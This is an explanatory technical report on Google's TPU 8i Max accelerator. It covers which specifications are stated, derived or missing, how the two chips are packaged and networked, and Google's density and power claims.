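# Google's TPU 8i Max: two chips on one package for long-context AI

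## What Google announced and the terms needed to follow it

TPU 8i Max is an AI accelerator, a processor specialised for neural network arithmetic. It consists of two of Google's TPU 8i chips on one package. Google intends it for models that have to work with a large amount of material at once, especially agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, announced it on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, along with another new system, TPU 8tx.

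Neither TPU 8i Max nor the ordinary TPU 8i is generally available. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, marks both "Coming soon", although Google introduced TPU 8i in April. Kitson (2026), in *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips to step up competition*, cites Bloomberg for a 2027 launch of TPU 8i Max. Any estimate of what TPU 8i Max can do that uses the published figures for TPU 8i is therefore based on a chip that most customers cannot yet rent. They can rent the two previous generations, Ironwood and Trillium.

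TPU stands for Tensor Processing Unit. Google began designing TPUs more than a decade ago for its own needs, such as voice recognition and translation. It now uses them to train and run its Gemini models and rents them out through Google Cloud. Most recently, it began letting customers install them in their own data centres. Vahdat says TPUs have nearly 100 customers, including AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities.

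TPU 8i Max contains no new compute chip. Vahdat told Bloomberg that both November systems are reconfigured versions of existing silicon, adapted to tasks customers had asked for. Slashdot's *Google Unveils Two New Specialized AI Chips to Widen Its Challenge* (2026) carries his remarks, by way of Quartz. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* says TPU 8i Max "isn't innovative on the surface". Google says reusing chips lets it deliver specialised systems in months rather than years. Bloomberg reported that Google's chip unit used to release one new processor every two years.

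### Four systems in one generation

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by running the network over enormous amounts of data. Inference is the use of the trained network, with its weights fixed, to produce answers for users. For most of the TPU's history, Google separated the two less sharply than it does now. At the Google Cloud Next conference on 22 April 2026, Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) presented a generation with a distinct chip for each. Techzine's *Google presents TPU 8t and TPU 8i chips; splits training and inference* explains that the "t" stands for training and the "i" for inference.

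TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* calls this the first split in the product line since 2015. ServeTheHome's coverage of Google's Hot Chips 2026 talk describes a smaller change, with Google releasing two chips in one year instead of alternating as before. Google's technical reason, given in Google Cloud's *8th generation TPUs*, is that training needs high computing throughput and fast links between chips, while real-time inference needs memory bandwidth and very short delays. A chip well suited to one devotes silicon and power to features the other hardly uses.

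With the November additions the eighth generation has four members, and Google gives them the following purposes:

- TPU 8t trains large models from scratch; up to 9,600 chips form one unit, and Google can link many such units into a single training cluster.
- TPU 8i runs models for users with short delays, and also handles post-training, the later rounds of training that turn a raw model into a usable assistant.
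- TPU 8tx, which combines the silicon of TPU 8t with an AMD host processor, runs models on sensitive data for governments and regulated companies, and can do small-scale training.
- TPU 8i Max runs models over very large context windows and fits the most computing power into each rack.

### One question about a long contract

Most of the terms used to discuss TPU 8i Max describe stages in a single process, so one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a lawyer gives a language model a 300-page contract and asks which clauses allow the supplier to raise its prices.

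Software first cuts the text into tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model takes in and produces. A token is often a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words or 1,500 pages, according to *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026). At that rate, the contract is about 200,000 tokens.

The context window is the number of tokens that a model can consider at once, and it has to hold the contract, the question and the answer. Smaller models often have windows of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, according to Dotson, so the contract fits only toward the top of that range. It fits easily in the million-token window of Google's Gemini. A coding agent may start with only a short instruction, then accumulate source files, error messages and records of its failed attempts until its window holds hundreds of thousands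 of tokens. Vahdat named coding, mathematics and drug discovery as the fields where long contexts matter.

The model starts on the lawyer's request by processing the whole input, a stage called prefill. Because all the contract's tokens are available from the start, the hardware can process thousands of them in parallel, using large matrix multiplications that keep its arithmetic units busy. The lawyer experiences prefill as the pause before the first word of the answer.

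Decode follows. The model now produces the answer one token at a time, and it cannot skip ahead, because each new token depends on the ones before it. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes through the model, one after another. (Some systems draft several tokens ahead and then check them, which shortens the chain without abolishing it.)

To produce a token that fits, the model draws on the contract's contents through a mechanism called attention. During prefill, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers for every token: a key, which is used for matching, and a value, which carries content. To produce the next token of the answer, the model computes a third list, called a query, compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens, and mixes their values in proportion to how well the keys match. If the answer so far is "The supplier may raise its prices under clause", the best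 matches should be in the passages on price adjustment.

The keys and values of the contract do not change while the answer grows, so the system stores them in the KV cache. Without it, the model would have to process all 200,000 tokens again for every token of the answer. The cache takes up memory, and in a standard model it grows with each token in the context. Every user with a different document needs a separate cache, whereas all users of a model can share a single copy of its weights.

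A system can store a KV cache outside the accelerator. In November 2026, Google Cloud released TPU Sync, an open-source library that moves blocks of KV cache between a TPU's memory, its host computer's memory and shared storage (InfoQ, *Google Open-Sources TPU Sync for KV Cache and Weight Transfer on TPUs*, 2026). If the lawyer returns after lunch with a second question, a system that has kept the cache can reload it and skip most of the prefill.

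### The hardware that does the work

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A package is the mounted unit that holds one or more dies and connects them to the circuit board. In AI accelerators, the package usually holds memory beside the dies as well. Engineers use "chip" for both a single die and a finished processor made of several. The difference between a die and a package matters because data generally travels faster, and with less energy, between two dies in one package than between two packages on a board. One benefit Google Cloud cites is that TPU 8i Max fits twice the silicon into the existing rack footprint, which gives a data centre more computing power per square foot and per watt.

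HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, consists of stacked memory dies placed close to the compute dies. In the lawyer's case, it holds the model's weights and most or all of the contract's KV cache. HBM's capacity is how much data it can hold, which determines whether the weights and cache fit. Its bandwidth is how much data it can deliver each second, which limits how fast the answer can appear.

Coverage of the announcement has confused memory bandwidth with capacity. Google Cloud promises double the HBM bandwidth of TPU 8i. Dotson wrote that the memory doubles, and 刘 (2026), in *谷歌加速挑战英伟达？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, wrote that capacity does. Two complete TPU 8i chips would bring twice the capacity, but Google does not claim this on its product page, and Tom's Hardware lists the capacity as "Not stated". The omission matters to buyers with very long contexts, because a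 cache that does not fit has to go somewhere slower or be spread over more hardware.

SRAM is memory on the compute silicon itself. It is much faster to reach than HBM but takes far more silicon per bit, so chips have little of it. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, a TPU 8i has 750 times as much HBM as SRAM. The TPU 8i still has a lot of SRAM for a chip of its kind. StorageReview's *Google announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* describes TPU 8i as built around keeping the KV cache on the silicon. How much of a 200,000-token cache can stay there depends on the model and on how many chips split the cache.

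FP4 is a number format that stores each number in four bits. Four bits allow only sixteen patterns, and practical schemes add a scale factor shared by a block of numbers. An FP4 weight takes a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one, and hardware that supports FP4 can usually do more operations per second in it than in larger formats. Chip makers report this speed in FP4 PFLOPS, or quadrillions of floating-point operations per second. These are peak figures, and a model that needs 8-bit or 16-bit numbers in some or all of its layers to stay accurate will not reach them.

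Large models need more than one package. A pod is a large cluster of TPUs joined by a dedicated high-speed network, and Google Cloud rents out parts of pods, which it calls slices. Software can treat a slice as a single machine, with the weights and the KV cache divided among its chips. The chips have to exchange partial results for every token they produce, so the network adds delay to the lawyer's answer.

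### The memory wall

Google presents TPU 8i Max as a response to the "memory wall", where processors can calculate faster than memory can supply them with data and so spend part of their time waiting. *Memory bottlenecks in AI* (Anthony, 2026) reports that other companies' processors also sit idle as inference grows, and describes optical links and shared pools of memory as remedies.

The wall comes from how often the hardware can reuse each number it fetches. A TPU multiplies matrices in a systolic array, a grid of arithmetic units that pass numbers from one to the next, so that each number read from memory is used in many multiplications. This works very well in prefill, where the same weights apply to thousands of the contract's tokens. In decode, each user has only one new token per step, so the hardware reads the weights that the step needs, uses them once for the lawyer, and reads them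 again for the next token.

Operators reduce the problem by serving many users together, so that one read of the weights produces a token for each of them. This doesn't help with the KV cache. Fifty lawyers with fifty different contracts need fifty caches, and in a standard model each decode step reads all of them. As contexts get longer, reading these caches takes up a larger share of memory traffic, and grouping users does not reduce it. This is the best reason to think that long-context work justifies its own hardware. Agents strengthen the case, because one user request can set off a long chain of further requests to the model. Google's description of the wall mentions "dozens of AI agents" working together.

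Suppose, as a made-up example, that one decode step needs 5 milliseconds of arithmetic and 20 milliseconds of memory reads, and that the two overlap. The step takes 20 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for three-quarters of it. Doubling the computing power alone cuts the arithmetic to 2.5 milliseconds, but the step still takes 20. Doubling the memory bandwidth alone cuts the step to 10 milliseconds. Doubling both also gives 10 milliseconds, with the arithmetic units again idle for three-quarters of the time.

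TPU 8i Max fits the last case. Google Cloud writes that it scales compute and memory "in lockstep", doubling compute, SRAM and HBM bandwidth so that large workloads do not stall. The lawyer's answer in the example would appear twice as fast, provided that the two chips can divide the work without delaying each other. But the ratio of computing power to bandwidth is the same as in TPU 8i, so a workload that leaves one TPU 8i waiting for memory would leave a TPU 8i Max waiting for about the same share of the time.

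TPU 8i Max offers twice as much of everything on Google's list as one TPU 8i. A buyer who would otherwise use two TPU 8i chips in separate packages gets the same compute, SRAM and bandwidth, so any advantage has to come from the connection between the two chips or from the space and power they save in the rack.

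## Checking the specification: what is stated, derived and missing

Google published a table of figures for TPU 8i in April. For TPU 8i Max, Google Cloud's product page lists only a doubling of compute, SRAM and HBM bandwidth. Readers can calculate those figures by doubling the TPU 8i values, but they can't derive any other figures this way.

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), written by two members of the Google Cloud team, gives TPU 8i a peak of 10.1 FP4 PFLOPS, 384 MB of SRAM, 288 GB of HBM and 8,601 GB/s of HBM bandwidth. Like this report, Tom's Hardware doubles these figures and labels the results as derived. In the table, "stated" means Google has given the figure, "derived" means it follows by arithmetic from figures Google has given, and "not stated" means any number would be a guess.

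| | TPU 8i | TPU 8i Max |
|---|---|---|
| Peak compute, FP4 PFLOPS | 10.1 (stated) | about 20.2 (derived) |
| SRAM | 384 MB (stated) | 768 MB (derived) |
| HBM bandwidth | 8,601 GB/s (stated) | about 17,200 GB/s (derived) |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB (stated) | not stated |
| FP4 operations per byte of HBM bandwidth | about 1,174 (derived) | about 1,174 (derived) |
| ICI bandwidth | 19.2 Tb/s (stated) | not stated |
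| Network layout | Boardfly (stated) | not stated |
| Pod size | up to 1,152 chips, 1,024 active (stated) | not stated |
| Host processor | Arm-based Axion (stated) | not stated |
| Power | not stated | not stated |
| Price | not stated | not stated |

The derived figures are less exact than they look. Google wrote only "double", so the bandwidth is best read as about 17 TB/s. Google also didn't specify which kind of compute doubles. It probably meant FP4, the only format for which the April table gives a speed. For TPU 8t, Gupta and Mugazambi write that FP4 doubles the throughput of the matrix units, presumably compared with 8-bit arithmetic. If that also holds for TPU 8i, peak 8-bit compute would be about 5 PFLOPS on TPU 8i and 10 PFLOPS on TPU 8i Max.

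The 768 MB of SRAM is the sum of 384 MB on each chip. A program can treat it as one pool only if the link between the chips is fast enough.

### How much HBM does it have?

HBM capacity is the most important number missing from the table. Dotson's phrase "double the high-bandwidth memory" is weak evidence that the capacity doubles. The sentence follows the order of Google's list (compute, SRAM, HBM), and the phrase was probably meant to be "double the HBM bandwidth". Spelling out "HBM" there gives the clumsy "high-bandwidth memory bandwidth", and deleting the repeated word turns a claim about speed into a claim about size.

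HBM comes in stacks, and each stack adds both capacity and bandwidth. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a slide on which Google showed its two chips unlabelled and asked the audience to identify them. The training chip, TPU 8t, had six HBM stacks and the inference chip, TPU 8i, had eight. Dividing TPU 8t's 216 GB by six and TPU 8i's 288 GB by eight gives 36 GB per stack in both cases, which is a good sign that the stack counts are right and that both chips use stacks of the same size.

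Each of TPU 8i's stacks then supplies 8,601 ÷ 8, or about 1,075 GB/s. Google's table lists the memory only as HBM, but heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* identifies it as HBM3e, and 1,075 GB/s is a normal speed for a stack of that type. At that speed, TPU 8i Max needs sixteen stacks to reach 17,200 GB/s, and sixteen stacks of 36 GB hold 576 GB.

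The estimate of sixteen stacks, based on bandwidth, is fairly safe. Even with faster HBM3e at 1,250 GB/s per stack, near the top of what memory makers advertise, the package would still need fourteen. The next type, HBM4, could change the estimate more. Its interface is twice as wide, so eight stacks could supply the whole 17 TB/s and leave the capacity at 288 GB. But HBM4 would need different memory circuits on the compute silicon, and Google built TPU 8i Max from chips it already had. Tom's Hardware suggests the two-chip design may be a way to double bandwidth without moving to HBM4.

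The inference from sixteen stacks to 576 GB is weaker. A stack's bandwidth depends mainly on the width and speed of its interface, while its capacity depends on the number and capacity of its memory dies. Google could therefore use shorter stacks, with less memory in each, and still advertise double the bandwidth. HBM3e is also sold in 24 GB stacks, and sixteen of those would hold 384 GB. Shorter stacks cost less, which might appeal to Google when memory is expensive. Taller 48 GB stacks would raise the total to 768 GB.

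Google's product page doesn't give the TPU 8i Max's HBM capacity, but that is only weak evidence against 576 GB. Google would have good reason to advertise twice the memory on a chip for very long contexts, if the chip had it. But the page doesn't give the HBM capacity of any of the six TPUs it describes, including the two that customers can already rent.

The best estimate of the package's memory is 576 GB, which is much better than the estimate of 288 GB. But it isn't certain enough to base a contract on, because Google's product page doesn't rule out 24 GB stacks. A workload that needs 450 GB on one package would fit with 36 GB stacks but not with 24 GB stacks.

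### What doubling everything leaves unchanged

TPU 8i's published figures are 10.1 quadrillion FP4 operations per second and 8.601 trillion bytes per second of HBM bandwidth, which works out to about 1,174 operations per byte. The ratio is the same for TPU 8i Max because compute and bandwidth scale "in lockstep".

This ratio is the number of operations the chip must perform for each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. One byte holds two FP4 weights, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a byte of weights provides four operations per token. Reaching 1,174 operations per byte takes about 294 tokens that use the same weights at the same time.

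Prefill easily exceeds that number. In decode, 64 users normally supply only 64 tokens per step, so each byte of weights is used in 256 operations, about 22% of what the chip could perform while reading it. The arithmetic units would then be busy at most 22% of the time on both TPU 8i and TPU 8i Max. This simplified example counts only the weights. Reading the users' KV caches would lower the percentage further.

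TPU 8t has a higher ratio than TPU 8i, about 1,930 operations per byte, because it has more compute and less bandwidth. ServeTheHome reports Google's explanation that inference needs more HBM per unit of compute. Google had already moved the balance toward memory with TPU 8i, and it kept that balance in the larger TPU 8i Max.

The time to read all of HBM once may also stay the same. On TPU 8i it is 288 GB divided by 8,601 GB/s, or about 33 milliseconds, and it would not change if TPU 8i Max doubles both the capacity, to 576 GB, and the bandwidth. If a model's weights and caches fill the memory and the chip has to read all of it for every token, each user gets at most about 30 tokens a second. Real systems will be slower, since they rarely sustain the peak bandwidth.

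A buyer can therefore use the extra memory system to hold twice as much material as one TPU 8i or to read the same amount twice as fast, but not both at once. Reading a full 576 GB takes about 33 milliseconds, the same as reading 288 GB on one TPU 8i, while reading only 288 GB takes about 17. If the capacity turns out to be 384 GB, a full read would take about 22 milliseconds.

### Network, host, power and price

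Google's list of what doubles leaves out the ICI, the links that connect a TPU to the others in its pod. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives TPU 8i an ICI bandwidth of 19.2 terabits per second, or 2,400 GB/s, so the chip can read its own HBM about 3.6 times as fast as it can exchange data with other chips. If TPU 8i Max keeps the links of both its chips, the package has 38.4 Tb/s and the ratio is unchanged. If it has the external links of only one, its HBM is more than seven times as fast as its network. The ratio could also fall between these, for instance if Google uses some of the existing links to join the two chips to each other. With less external bandwidth, a large model spread over dozens of packages could lose much of the benefit of the extra compute, though a model that fits on one package would hardly be affected.

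Pod size is uncertain for a similar reason. A TPU 8i pod has 36 groups of eight boards with four chips each, or 1,152 chips. Gupta and Mugazambi count up to 1,024 of them as active, and these hold about 295 TB of HBM. If Google puts 1,024 TPU 8i Max packages in a pod, and each has 576 GB, the total is about 590 TB. If it limits the pod to 1,024 chips in 512 packages, the total stays at about 295 TB and the pod takes up less room. Google Cloud's promise of twice the silicon in the existing rack footprint is compatible with both.

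Inferring TPU 8i Max's network layout and host processor from TPU 8i is risky, because Google can change the system around a chip it reuses. For TPU 8tx, Google kept TPU 8t's silicon but replaced the Axion host and swapped the 3D torus network for Boardfly.

The number of hosts matters as well as their type, and Google doubled the number per server when it designed TPU 8i. According to ServeTheHome, Google pairs every two TPU 8i chips with one Axion processor. At the same ratio, each TPU 8i Max package would have its own Axion. If Google instead keeps one processor for every two packages, each processor would serve four chips. This would be awkward for long contexts, since the host prepares the input and its memory is a natural place for KV caches that don't fit in HBM.

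Google has published power-efficiency ratios but no wattages. Vahdat says TPU 8i delivers up to twice the performance per watt of Ironwood. Google Cloud promises that TPU 8i Max gives more computing power per square foot and per watt. Putting twice the silicon in a rack explains the gain per square foot but not the gain per watt, because two identical chips running at full speed do twice the work of one and use about twice the power. Any gain per watt has to come from elsewhere, such as shorter connections or shared server parts, and Google has given no figure for it. A customer who wants to install TPU 8i Max in its own data centre needs the wattage of a full rack, which could be close to double that of a TPU 8i rack if the number of packages per rack stays the same. Vahdat says TPU 8i already depends on liquid cooling.

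Google hasn't published a price for TPU 8i or TPU 8i Max. It claims up to 80% better performance per dollar for TPU 8i than for Ironwood, but Gupta and Mugazambi say this gain applies particularly to large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, when they have to answer with little delay. Reading a million tokens of code is a different workload, so the 80% figure may not apply to TPU 8i Max. A price per chip would also be ambiguous until Google says whether it counts a TPU 8i Max package as one chip or two.

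Google normally fills many of these gaps when it releases a TPU. For Trillium, Google Cloud's technical documentation lists peak speeds in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, 32 GB of HBM per chip, 800 GB/s of ICI bandwidth per chip, eight chips and 1,536 GiB of ordinary memory per host, and 256 chips per pod. A similar page for TPU 8i Max would settle the capacity question.

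## How the two chips are packaged and connected

Each TPU 8i already consists of several dies, so how much Google can gain by mounting two of the chips on one package depends on what each chip contains.

### Inside one TPU 8i

A TPU 8i has two compute dies, one I/O die and eight stacks of HBM. Each compute die holds a TensorCore, the part of a TPU that contains the systolic array and does most of a model's arithmetic. The I/O die holds the circuits for the ICI links to other chips, along with a new unit, the Collectives Acceleration Engine (CAE). Gupta and Mugazambi describe this division, and according to ServeTheHome, it matches the block diagram Google presented at the Hot Chips conference.

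According to StorageReview, four HBM stacks attach directly to each TensorCore, so each core has half of the chip's memory next to it. The same article says Google chose two smaller cores instead of the single large one in TPU 8t so that one can calculate while the other waits. In decode, a chip alternates between short bursts of matrix arithmetic and pauses for choosing the next token, routing data and waiting for other chips, which would leave a single large core idle during each pause.

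### Adding up results next to the network

When a model is split across chips because it is too large for one, they have to combine their results many times for each token. Suppose one number in a layer's output is the sum of 8,000 products, and four chips each hold a quarter of the weights. Each chip can add up only its own 2,000 products. Before the next layer can start, the chips have to add the four partial sums and give every chip the total. This is an all-reduce, the most common collective. A model with 60 layers and two all-reduces per layer performs 120 of them, one after another, for every token of the lawyer's answer.

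Ironwood has four SparseCores on its compute dies. Google originally built these small units for the scattered memory lookups of recommendation systems. They also speed up collectives, according to a slide in ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025). TPU 8i replaces the four SparseCores with one CAE on the I/O die, beside the network hardware. A partial sum that arrives from another chip no longer has to travel to a compute die to be added and then back again. ServeTheHome reports that this saves the transfer time and avoids reading and writing HBM along the way.

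Google claims that the CAE cuts the on-chip latency of collectives by a factor of five, and StorageReview gives Ironwood as the baseline. On-chip latency excludes the time data spends on cables and passing through other chips, as well as the arithmetic and memory reads between collectives. xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8* points out that Google has neither explained how it arrived at the factor of five nor given an overall performance gain.

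Suppose each collective takes 10 microseconds, half of it inside the chips and half on the network. The 120 collectives then take 1.2 milliseconds per token. If the CAE cuts the on-chip half from 5 microseconds to 1, each collective takes 6 microseconds and all 120 take 0.72 milliseconds. If the rest of the work for a token takes 2 milliseconds, the total falls by 15%, from 3.2 to 2.72 milliseconds. If the rest takes 20 milliseconds because the chips are reading very large KV caches, the total falls by only about 2%. The CAE therefore helps most when contexts are short and answers have to come very quickly, but Google intends TPU 8i Max for long contexts.

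The CAE also speeds up decode more than prefill. In decode, one all-reduce might combine 8,000 numbers of two bytes each, or 16 kilobytes, which the chip's ICI links can carry in about a hundredth of a microsecond. Nearly all the delay is therefore fixed overhead, which the CAE reduces. A prefill step that handles 8,000 tokens at once has to combine 128 megabytes, which takes at least 100 microseconds at full link speed, so saving 4 microseconds makes little difference.

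StorageReview contrasts the CAE with Nvidia's GPUs, which the NCCL library coordinates in software. But xpu.pub notes that Nvidia has long offered hardware acceleration for collectives too, though it is unclear how many customers use it. Google's advantage may be that it writes much of the software that runs on its own chips.

### What two chips on one package imply

Two unmodified TPU 8i chips would give the package four compute dies, two I/O dies with a CAE on each, and sixteen HBM stacks. Google has not disclosed how the two chips communicate, how fast the link is, or how it assembles the package.

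Reusing existing silicon limits how the two chips can be connected, because a die can exchange data only through interface circuits built into it. TPU 8i already has ICI links, so the simplest design would wire one or more of them directly between the chips inside the package. This needs no new silicon, but each connection would still be an ordinary ICI link, only shorter. A dedicated die-to-die interface could carry much more data, but Google would have had to build one into TPU 8i from the start or make a new I/O die for TPU 8i Max. Vahdat described the November systems as reconfigured versions of existing silicon, which makes a new die less likely but doesn't rule it out.

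Ironwood has a dedicated interface between its two compute dies and, according to Google (2025), was the first TPU with two. ServeTheHome says Google used two dies to get past the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, which caps the size of a single die. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* describes a package with the two compute dies in the centre, four HBM stacks on each side of them and what look like I/O dies along the top. A TPU 8i has a similar layout, so TPU 8i Max resembles two Ironwood-style packages merged into one.

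Google publishes the speed of the link between Ironwood's two dies only as a ratio. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* says it is six times as fast as a one-dimensional ICI link. If that means one of the chip's six ICI links, each of which provides 200 GB/s counting both directions, the die-to-die link provides 1,200 GB/s, or 600 GB/s each way. If it means the pair of links along one axis of the network, the die-to-die link provides 2,400 GB/s, or 1,200 GB/s each way. Each die can read its own HBM at about 3,690 GB/s, so a core reads the other die's memory at between about a sixth and a third of the speed at which it reads its own.

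Software for Ironwood has to account for each half of the chip having its own memory space. The two halves exchange data through collectives, as separate chips do. JAX, Google's library for numerical programs, lists two devices for every Ironwood chip, so a machine with four chips appears to have eight. Two earlier generations, TPU v4 and v5p, used a scheme called MegaCore, in which two cores shared one memory and appeared to programs as a single core. Google Cloud says that giving up MegaCore made Ironwood cheaper and more efficient to manufacture.

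If Google treats TPU 8i like Ironwood, each TPU 8i will appear to software as two devices and each TPU 8i Max as four, each with a quarter of the package's memory. The 768 MB of SRAM would then be split into four pools of 192 MB. A program that keeps the lawyer's KV cache on one package would have to divide it among the four devices, for instance by giving each device some of the model's attention heads, which compute attention in parallel.

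This is a limited obstacle because serving software already divides large models among many devices. Gupta and Mugazambi say that XLA, Google's compiler, handles the network layout and the CAE without changes to the model's code. But dividing a model adds delay whenever the devices exchange results. The most useful additions to Google's documentation would be the number of devices per package, the memory each can address, and the bandwidth between each pair.

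### The manufacturing process

Sources disagree about which process the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses to make the compute dies. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* says both TPU 8t and TPU 8i use TSMC's N3 family of 3-nanometre processes. heise online writes that TSMC "apparently" uses 2-nanometre technology, which is newer and more expensive. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* also says 2 nanometres.

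The Next Web is the least reliable of the three sources. It reports one compute die and six HBM stacks for TPU 8i, and two compute dies and eight stacks for TPU 8t. Google has since shown eight stacks on TPU 8i and six on TPU 8t, so the article either swapped the two chips or relied on plans that changed. Because heise online hedges its report, N3 is somewhat more likely, but Google has not confirmed either process. Google's claim of up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt doesn't show which process it used, because 4-bit arithmetic could account for much of the gain. The process matters little to a buyer, who can measure speed and power directly. TPU 8i Max should use the same process as TPU 8i.

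The packaging method could matter more because it affects both the link between the chips and their supply. TSMC's CoWoS process mounts the dies and the HBM side by side on a layer of silicon or similar material that carries very fine wiring. Intel's alternative, EMIB, embeds small silicon bridges in the package only where two dies meet. James (2026) writes in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* that TSMC's CoWoS lines are sold out through 2027 and that Google has reportedly reserved Intel's capacity for 2028. If TPU 8i Max launches in 2027, it will be too early to use that Intel capacity, so CoWoS is the better guess.

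Google could place all the dies on one large CoWoS layer, which would allow a wide, fast link between the two chips. The layer would have to be very big, since sixteen HBM stacks of roughly 11 by 11 millimetres each would alone cover more than twice the reticle limit. Google could instead assemble two TPU 8i modules separately and mount both on a larger circuit substrate. This would be easier and would fit a development time of months, but the substrate's coarser wiring would limit the link.

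### From one board to a whole pod

Most large models will need more than one package, so the network between packages matters too. Google built TPU 8i's network, Boardfly, to replace the 3D torus of earlier TPUs. In a 3D torus, chips sit in a three-dimensional grid, each linked directly to six neighbours, and the two ends of every row are linked to form a ring. Data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between, and each link it crosses is called a hop.

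Data can travel in either direction around a ring, so the farthest chip is halfway round. That is four hops away on a ring of eight chips and eight hops away on a ring of sixteen. Google's comparison uses 1,024 chips in an 8 × 8 × 16 torus, so the longest route takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. The average route takes eight.

Boardfly has three levels. Four chips share a board, which has 16 external connections. Eight boards form a group, and each board uses 11 of its connections for copper cables to the other seven. The remaining five on each board give the group 40 optical connections, enough to link it directly to each of the other 35 groups.

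Up to 1,024 of the pod's 1,152 chips are active at a time, which leaves at least 128, or four groups' worth, in reserve. The reserve is probably there to replace chips that fail. ServeTheHome reports that with TPU 8t, Google drops a failed chip from the network, brings in a spare and resumes from saved data.

On the longest route, data crosses the pod in seven hops:

1. across the sender's board, to the chip with a cable to the right neighbouring board;
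2. over copper to that board;
3. across it, to the chip with the optical link to the destination group;
4. over the optical link;
5. across the board where the data arrives;
6. over copper to the destination board;
7. across that board to the receiving chip.

This count assumes that every chip has a direct link to the other three on its board. Gupta and Mugazambi call the four chips fully connected in a caption but a ring in the text. In a ring, opposite chips are two hops apart, so the four crossings within boards could take eight hops, making the whole route eleven. The published maximum is seven, which favours full connection. The bandwidth fits a ring better, since six links at twice Ironwood's speed add up to exactly the 19.2 Tb/s that Google states, while a fully connected chip would need seven links. The hop count is the more direct evidence because it follows from how the chips are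 wired.

The optical links pass through optical circuit switches, which use tiny mirrors to direct light from one fibre into another. These switches determine which fibres connect, but they don't read or sort the data, and the chips do the forwarding. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* is therefore misleading when it describes Boardfly as a fabric of switches instead of direct links between neighbours.

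Boardfly's longest route is shorter than the torus's average route. Google claims up to 50% better latency for workloads that communicate heavily, especially mixture-of-experts models. In these models, the weights a token needs may be on any chip, so any chip may have to reach any other. StorageReview notes that Boardfly gives up some bandwidth for collectives that pass data around a ring, which suit a torus and are common in training. A customer who rents a single group of 32 chips gains less from the long-distance design, because no route within a group needs more than three hops.

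How much of this applies to TPU 8i Max depends on what Google puts in each position. The table assumes Google keeps Boardfly and mounts four TPU 8i Max packages on a board in place of four TPU 8i chips. The TPU 8i column follows Google's published design, and the other two are derived from it.

| | TPU 8i | TPU 8i Max, same number of packages | TPU 8i Max, same number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
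| Chips per board | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Boards per group | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Groups per pod | 36 | 36 | 18 |
| Packages per pod | 1,152 | 1,152 | 576 |
| Chips per pod | 1,152 | 2,304 | 1,152 |
| Active chips, at most | 1,024 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Longest route between packages | 7 hops | 7 hops | 7 hops |
| Longest route between chips | 7 hops | 8 or 9 hops | 8 or 9 hops |

The last row depends on whether both chips in a package keep all their external links. If they do, the pod amounts to two Boardfly networks side by side, and data needs at most one extra hop, inside a package, to cross between them. If only one chip has external links, its partner's traffic passes through it, which can add a hop at each end. The two chips would also share that one chip's network bandwidth, which would hurt performance more than the extra hops.

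### Testing the density claim

Google says TPU 8i Max fits twice the silicon into the existing rack footprint. xpu.pub treats each Boardfly group as one rack, which would put 32 chips and about 323 FP4 PFLOPS in a TPU 8i rack. The same rack with 32 TPU 8i Max packages would have about 646 PFLOPS. If the spacing between racks stays the same, compute per square foot doubles.

The gain per watt that Google Cloud promises must come from shorter connections or shared equipment, because density alone can't produce it. A rough calculation, assuming 1,000 watts per TPU 8i chip, shows how large each effect might be.

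Moving data within a package takes less energy than moving it across a board. If putting one 3.2 Tb/s ICI link inside the package saves 4 picojoules per bit, that saves about 13 watts, less than 1% of the power used by a 2,000-watt package.

Sharing equipment could save more energy. Suppose the host processors, pumps, network equipment and power supplies of a TPU 8i rack use 8 kilowatts on top of the chips' 32, for a total of 40. If a TPU 8i Max rack needs 64 kilowatts for its chips and the same 8 for everything else, it has twice the compute for 72 kilowatts, a gain of 11% per watt. If the shared equipment's power use doubles too, the gain disappears. Google could also save energy by running the chips at a lower clock speed and voltage, but it can't slow them much and still deliver the doubled compute it promised.

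Density therefore helps customers most when they are short of floor space. In the example, a site with 10 megawatts for its racks can run either 250 TPU 8i racks with 8,000 chips or 138 TPU 8i Max racks with about 8,800. The Max racks provide 10% more computing power and free almost half of the floor space. If the site has a fixed power supply and empty floor space, only the extra computing power matters, and that gain depends on the assumption about shared equipment.

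The denser rack also needs more cooling. Even TPU 8i is too dense for air cooling, according to Wccftech's *Google Bets On The Agentic AI Era With Its AI Hypercomputer*. Each square millimetre of a compute die in TPU 8i Max should give off as much heat as in TPU 8i, so the cold plates, the metal blocks that carry coolant over the chips, need to remove about as much heat from each die. The rack as a whole gives off twice as much heat. If the cooling water warms by 10°C on its way through, removing 32 kilowatts takes about 46 litres a minute, and removing 64 kilowatts takes about 92.

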